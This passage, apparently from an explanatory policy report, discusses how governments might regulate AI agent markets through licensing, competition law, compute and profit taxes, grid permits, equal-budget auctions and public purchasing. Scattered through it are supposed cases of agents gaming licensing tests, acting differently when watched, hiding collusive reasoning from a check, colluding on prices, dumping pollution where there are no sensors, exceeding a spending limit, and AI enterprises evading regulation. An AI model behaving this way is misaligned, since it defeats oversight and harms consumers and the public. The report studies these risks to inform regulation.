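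The researchers also interviewed some companies in mid-2026. Few connected their agents on purpose, and agents that dealt with outsiders usually had narrow jobs, such as processing documents or answering customers' questions. Even start-ups mostly sold tightly limited agents. The sample is small, but like the payment records, it suggests that trade between agents is still rare. In one working system that comes close, Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but the suppliers still use people.

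In one of the report's hypothetical examples, an authorised agent makes an unauthorised purchase. A company lets its agent spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to the $10,000 it had intended. The agent checked its limit only when negotiations began, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer can't simply reverse the purchase because the seller is another organisation.

Standard forms don't prevent every dispute. In another example, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange an order for 18 units of coffee on 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents restate the terms before committing, and that marketplaces add a cooling-off period. Both measures would slow agents down, so companies may not adopt them unless their rivals must too.

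The report identifies problems that no company can solve, including how to stop a failure spreading across several platforms. It isn't clear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone's trade. Reid and colleagues leave lawmakers to choose the remedy, but warn that shared safeguards will be cheaper to build now than once large numbers of agents are trading.

### Licences for particular markets

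A government could also decide which agents may enter a market. Hadfield and Koh suggest an equivalent of occupational licensing, under which agents in law, finance or critical infrastructure would need special training and testing. Regulators might also restrict these agents to approved platforms, where their dealings are easier to monitor. Tomašev and colleagues describe how licensing could work with digital credentials. A licensing body signs a certificate, the agent presents it, and the other side's software checks the signature. The law could then forbid people to trade with unregistered agents.

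Requiring agents to pass a test for a licence creates demand for whatever the test measures. If hospitals could buy only from agents that had passed a test for reporting their own mistakes, developers would train for that skill even if customers had never asked for it. But they might train agents only to pass the test. To catch this, Reid and colleagues suggest telling an agent in some trials that it is being monitored and in others that it isn't, then comparing its behaviour.

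Licensing tends to favour large developers. Suppose the testing required for a licence costs $2 million per version. A developer with 100,000 customers can recover this by charging each of them $20, while one with 1,000 customers has to charge $2,000. Having to test each version also discourages frequent updates, some of which would fix faults.

Regulators may not be able to judge an agent by testing the finished product either. Hadfield and Koh contrast AI with cars, which regulators can test without seeing how the factory works. To evaluate an AI model, they may need to know about its training data and methods, which laboratories keep secret. Reid and colleagues add that testing can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that an agent has none, and that results become outdated as the agents around it change. A licence is therefore most useful for narrow tasks with clear standards, and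 is much weaker evidence about a general agent that may face situations nobody thought to test.

### Competition law for pricing agents

Competition law generally forbids agreements to fix prices, but agents in the pricing experiments kept prices high without any agreement. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this problem by forbidding companies to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or to pressure others into accepting the algorithm's prices. It probably wouldn't apply to four shops whose separate agents each learned that price cuts don't pay.

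Regulators can also limit the data that pricing software uses. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, the rental software company RealPage agreed with the US Justice Department to stop using competitors' current private data to set rents. This approach is consistent with the experiments in which agents charged less when they couldn't see rivals' prices. Such limits would make software that sets prices from a company's own costs easier to sell than software that tracks competitors. But online prices are public, and hiding them from pricing software would also make it harder for customers to compare shops.

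Companies are unlikely to voluntarily stop their agents from colluding because, as Reid and colleagues note, the collusion benefits them. If high prices earn a seller an extra $1 million and the chance of being caught is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $5 million to remove the incentive. Reid and colleagues propose that marketplaces look for matching price rises and require sellers to check their agents' written reasoning.

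Both checks can fail. If coffee beans become more expensive, honest cafés will raise their prices at the same time. And if developers train agents to pass the reasoning check, the agents may keep following the plan but stop writing it down. A regulator could instead compare prices with costs, but then it would have to decide what a fair price is, which competition law normally leaves to the market.

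### Taxes on compute and AI income

A tax on compute raises the cost of some kinds of AI more than others. Suppose an agent can do a task alone with $1.00 of compute, or with $0.50 of compute and $0.60 of a person's time. Without a tax, the agent works alone because this is 10 cents cheaper. With a 25% tax, working alone costs $1.25 and working with a person costs about $1.23. The tax would give developers more reason to build agents that use less compute or work well with people.

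The tax also causes waste, since the task now takes $1.10 of resources instead of $1.00. And it falls equally on an agent that searches for new drugs and one that haggles over car parks. A tax on profits avoids both problems if companies can deduct their costs, because the method that is cheaper before tax is still cheaper after it. But companies can shift profits abroad on paper more easily than they can move data centres.

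A tax on each sale between agents would be worse because, as Coase noted, sales taxes encourage firms to grow by doing more of the work themselves. In the earlier make-or-buy example, a tax above 25% would exceed the $0.30 that the enterprise saved by buying the service for $1.20. A value-added tax largely avoids this because businesses can reclaim the tax on what they buy.

In their primer *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood suggest that governments rely more on consumption taxes if AI does most of the work, because income from labour would shrink. If AI systems later used a large share of resources themselves, a tax on human consumption would miss much of the economy, and governments would have to tax the systems directly. They compare this to harvesting a resource that grows, where the best rate depends on how much people value income now over income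 later.

Suppose AI-run enterprises own $100 billion of machines. This stock grows by 20% each year, and the government then takes a share of the total.

| Share taken each year | Revenue in year 1 | Revenue in year 14 | Revenue in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6 billion | $33 billion | $268 billion |
| 10% | $12 billion | $33 billion | $112 billion |

The lower rate brings in more than the higher one from year 14, and more than twice as much by year 30, so a patient society might prefer it. But if the enterprises gain political influence as they grow, people who put off taxing them for 30 years may no longer be able to.

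Taxes can also steer AI through how governments spend the revenue, but this effect may be small. If a government takes $30 billion from AI-run enterprises and gives it to people who spend a tenth of it on AI, developers gain only $3 billion in new demand from people. The payments would help people afford food and rent far more than they would change the direction of AI research.

### Permission to connect to the grid

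Data centres need a grid connection, so whoever approves connections can limit the supply of compute. In the earlier regional example, refusing to connect another 100 megawatts of data centres would have kept the electricity price at $50 per megawatt-hour instead of letting it rise to about $90. Developers with less electricity than they wanted would have a stronger reason to build efficient models, and would save their compute for the customers who paid most.

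Texas's 2026 pause on data-centre approvals is an example of this approach. A pause is easy to enforce because nobody can hide a data centre, but it delays a centre that would analyse hospital scans as much as one that would run trading agents. Trade between agents accounts for very little of AI's electricity use so far, so a pause mainly affects other kinds of AI. It also protects the owners of existing data centres, who can charge more while competitors wait.

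Conditions on new grid connections can deal with the cost to households more precisely. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large new users to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. A state could also make data centres pay for new power stations. Both conditions would apply to all kinds of AI, but it is easier to switch off model training at short notice than agents that customers expect to answer at once.

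### Equal budgets, missions and public purchases

In ordinary markets, richer buyers have more influence over what gets built. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which every user starts with the same amount of virtual currency. Agents would bid on their users' behalf for shared resources such as computing time, data or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share.

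Suppose a city gives 100 residents 100 credits each and auctions 1,000 hours of computing and 500 passes to a map database. Half the residents want only computing, so together they spend 5,000 credits and get 20 hours each. The other half spend their 5,000 credits on the database and get ten passes each. Nobody envies anyone else's share, because each resident could have bought it for the same 100 credits. If the city also paid developers according to the credits that residents spent on their tools, a poor resident's wishes would count as much as a rich one's.

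Agents with equal budgets can still get unequal results. If winners pay what they bid, a weak agent that bids 8 credits an hour gets only 12.5 hours for its 100 credits, while agents that pay 5 get 20 hours. A better agent may also do more with each hour. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and note that the auction ignores people who have no agent or don't want one. The auction also needs a way to stop one person from claiming ten budgets under ten names. They suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for each other.

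Their "mission economies" would use a similar currency to reward agents for work on a public goal, such as fighting a pandemic or reducing plastic pollution. The name comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on missions in public policy. If a government paid credits for every measured fall in river pollution, agents could combine in many ways to earn them, and the government wouldn't have to choose a technology. But an agent might earn the most by persuading factories to release their waste where there are no sensors.

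Tomašev and colleagues also cite criticisms that earlier missions treated contested values as settled, relied too much on central control, listened to too few groups, chose winners in advance and harmed other goals. They concede that the approach has yet to succeed in many of the areas where people have proposed it. Reid and colleagues report that nobody has yet built a mission economy for agents at scale.

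Promising to buy a product is a simpler way to enlarge its market, and governments already do it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, so manufacturers could count on sales before they invested. In the earlier example of competing products, the average product for people earned $300 million and the average product for agents earned $1 billion. Because of the market-size effect, a promise to buy $700 million of, for example, an assistant that explains medical bills to patients would make it as attractive to build as the average product for agents.

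| Instrument | Who decides what is worth building | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-budget auction | Each user, through an agent | Better agents get more from the same budget |
| Mission economy | Whoever sets the goal | Agents may improve the measurement instead of the outcome |
| Public purchasing | Officials who choose the product | They may choose the wrong one |

A mission economy resembles public purchasing because agents will work for credits only if the credits buy something they need, such as computing time, and somebody has to pay for that. The main difference is that a mission rewards a result, while a purchase usually specifies a product. Public purchasing is the better choice when officials know what they want and can check it on delivery, but a mission makes more sense when nobody knows which solution will work and the result is easy to measure.

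None of these instruments could easily balance an agent market that kept growing faster than the human one. In the hypothetical crossover example, public buyers would have to spend an extra $67 billion in year 3 and $506 billion in year 4 to match agents' spending. Public money is more likely to protect a few capabilities that people need than to set the overall direction of AI.

### Moving to a laxer country

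An AI-run enterprise can change where it is registered far more easily than a factory can move. Companies in Critch's third story escape regulation this way. A rule is harder to evade if it applies to something the enterprise can't take with it.

Suppose an enterprise makes $40 million a year in profit, including $30 million from customers in one country. If that country taxes companies registered there at 20%, the enterprise owes $8 million and can avoid it by registering elsewhere. If the country instead taxes profit from sales to its residents at the same rate, the enterprise owes $6 million wherever it is based, and can avoid the tax only by giving up the $30 million. A ban on dealing with unregistered agents is also hard to avoid by moving abroad, because it binds local customers as well as foreign agents. Liability is harder to enforce abroad, though a country could require foreign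 agents to carry local insurance before they trade.

A company can't move a data centre it has already built, but it can avoid taxes on compute and limits on grid connections by building the next one in another country and serving the same customers over the internet. Countries that want the investment may then compete by offering cheap power and light rules. A government that acts alone might mainly change where AI runs, unless it also controls companies' access to customers in its country.

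That access matters less to an enterprise that sells mostly to other agents. If the enterprise in the example made only $1 million of its profit from the country's residents, it could ignore the country's rules at little cost. Governments would then have to tax or withhold the electricity, land and chips that the enterprise uses, which only the countries that supply them could do.
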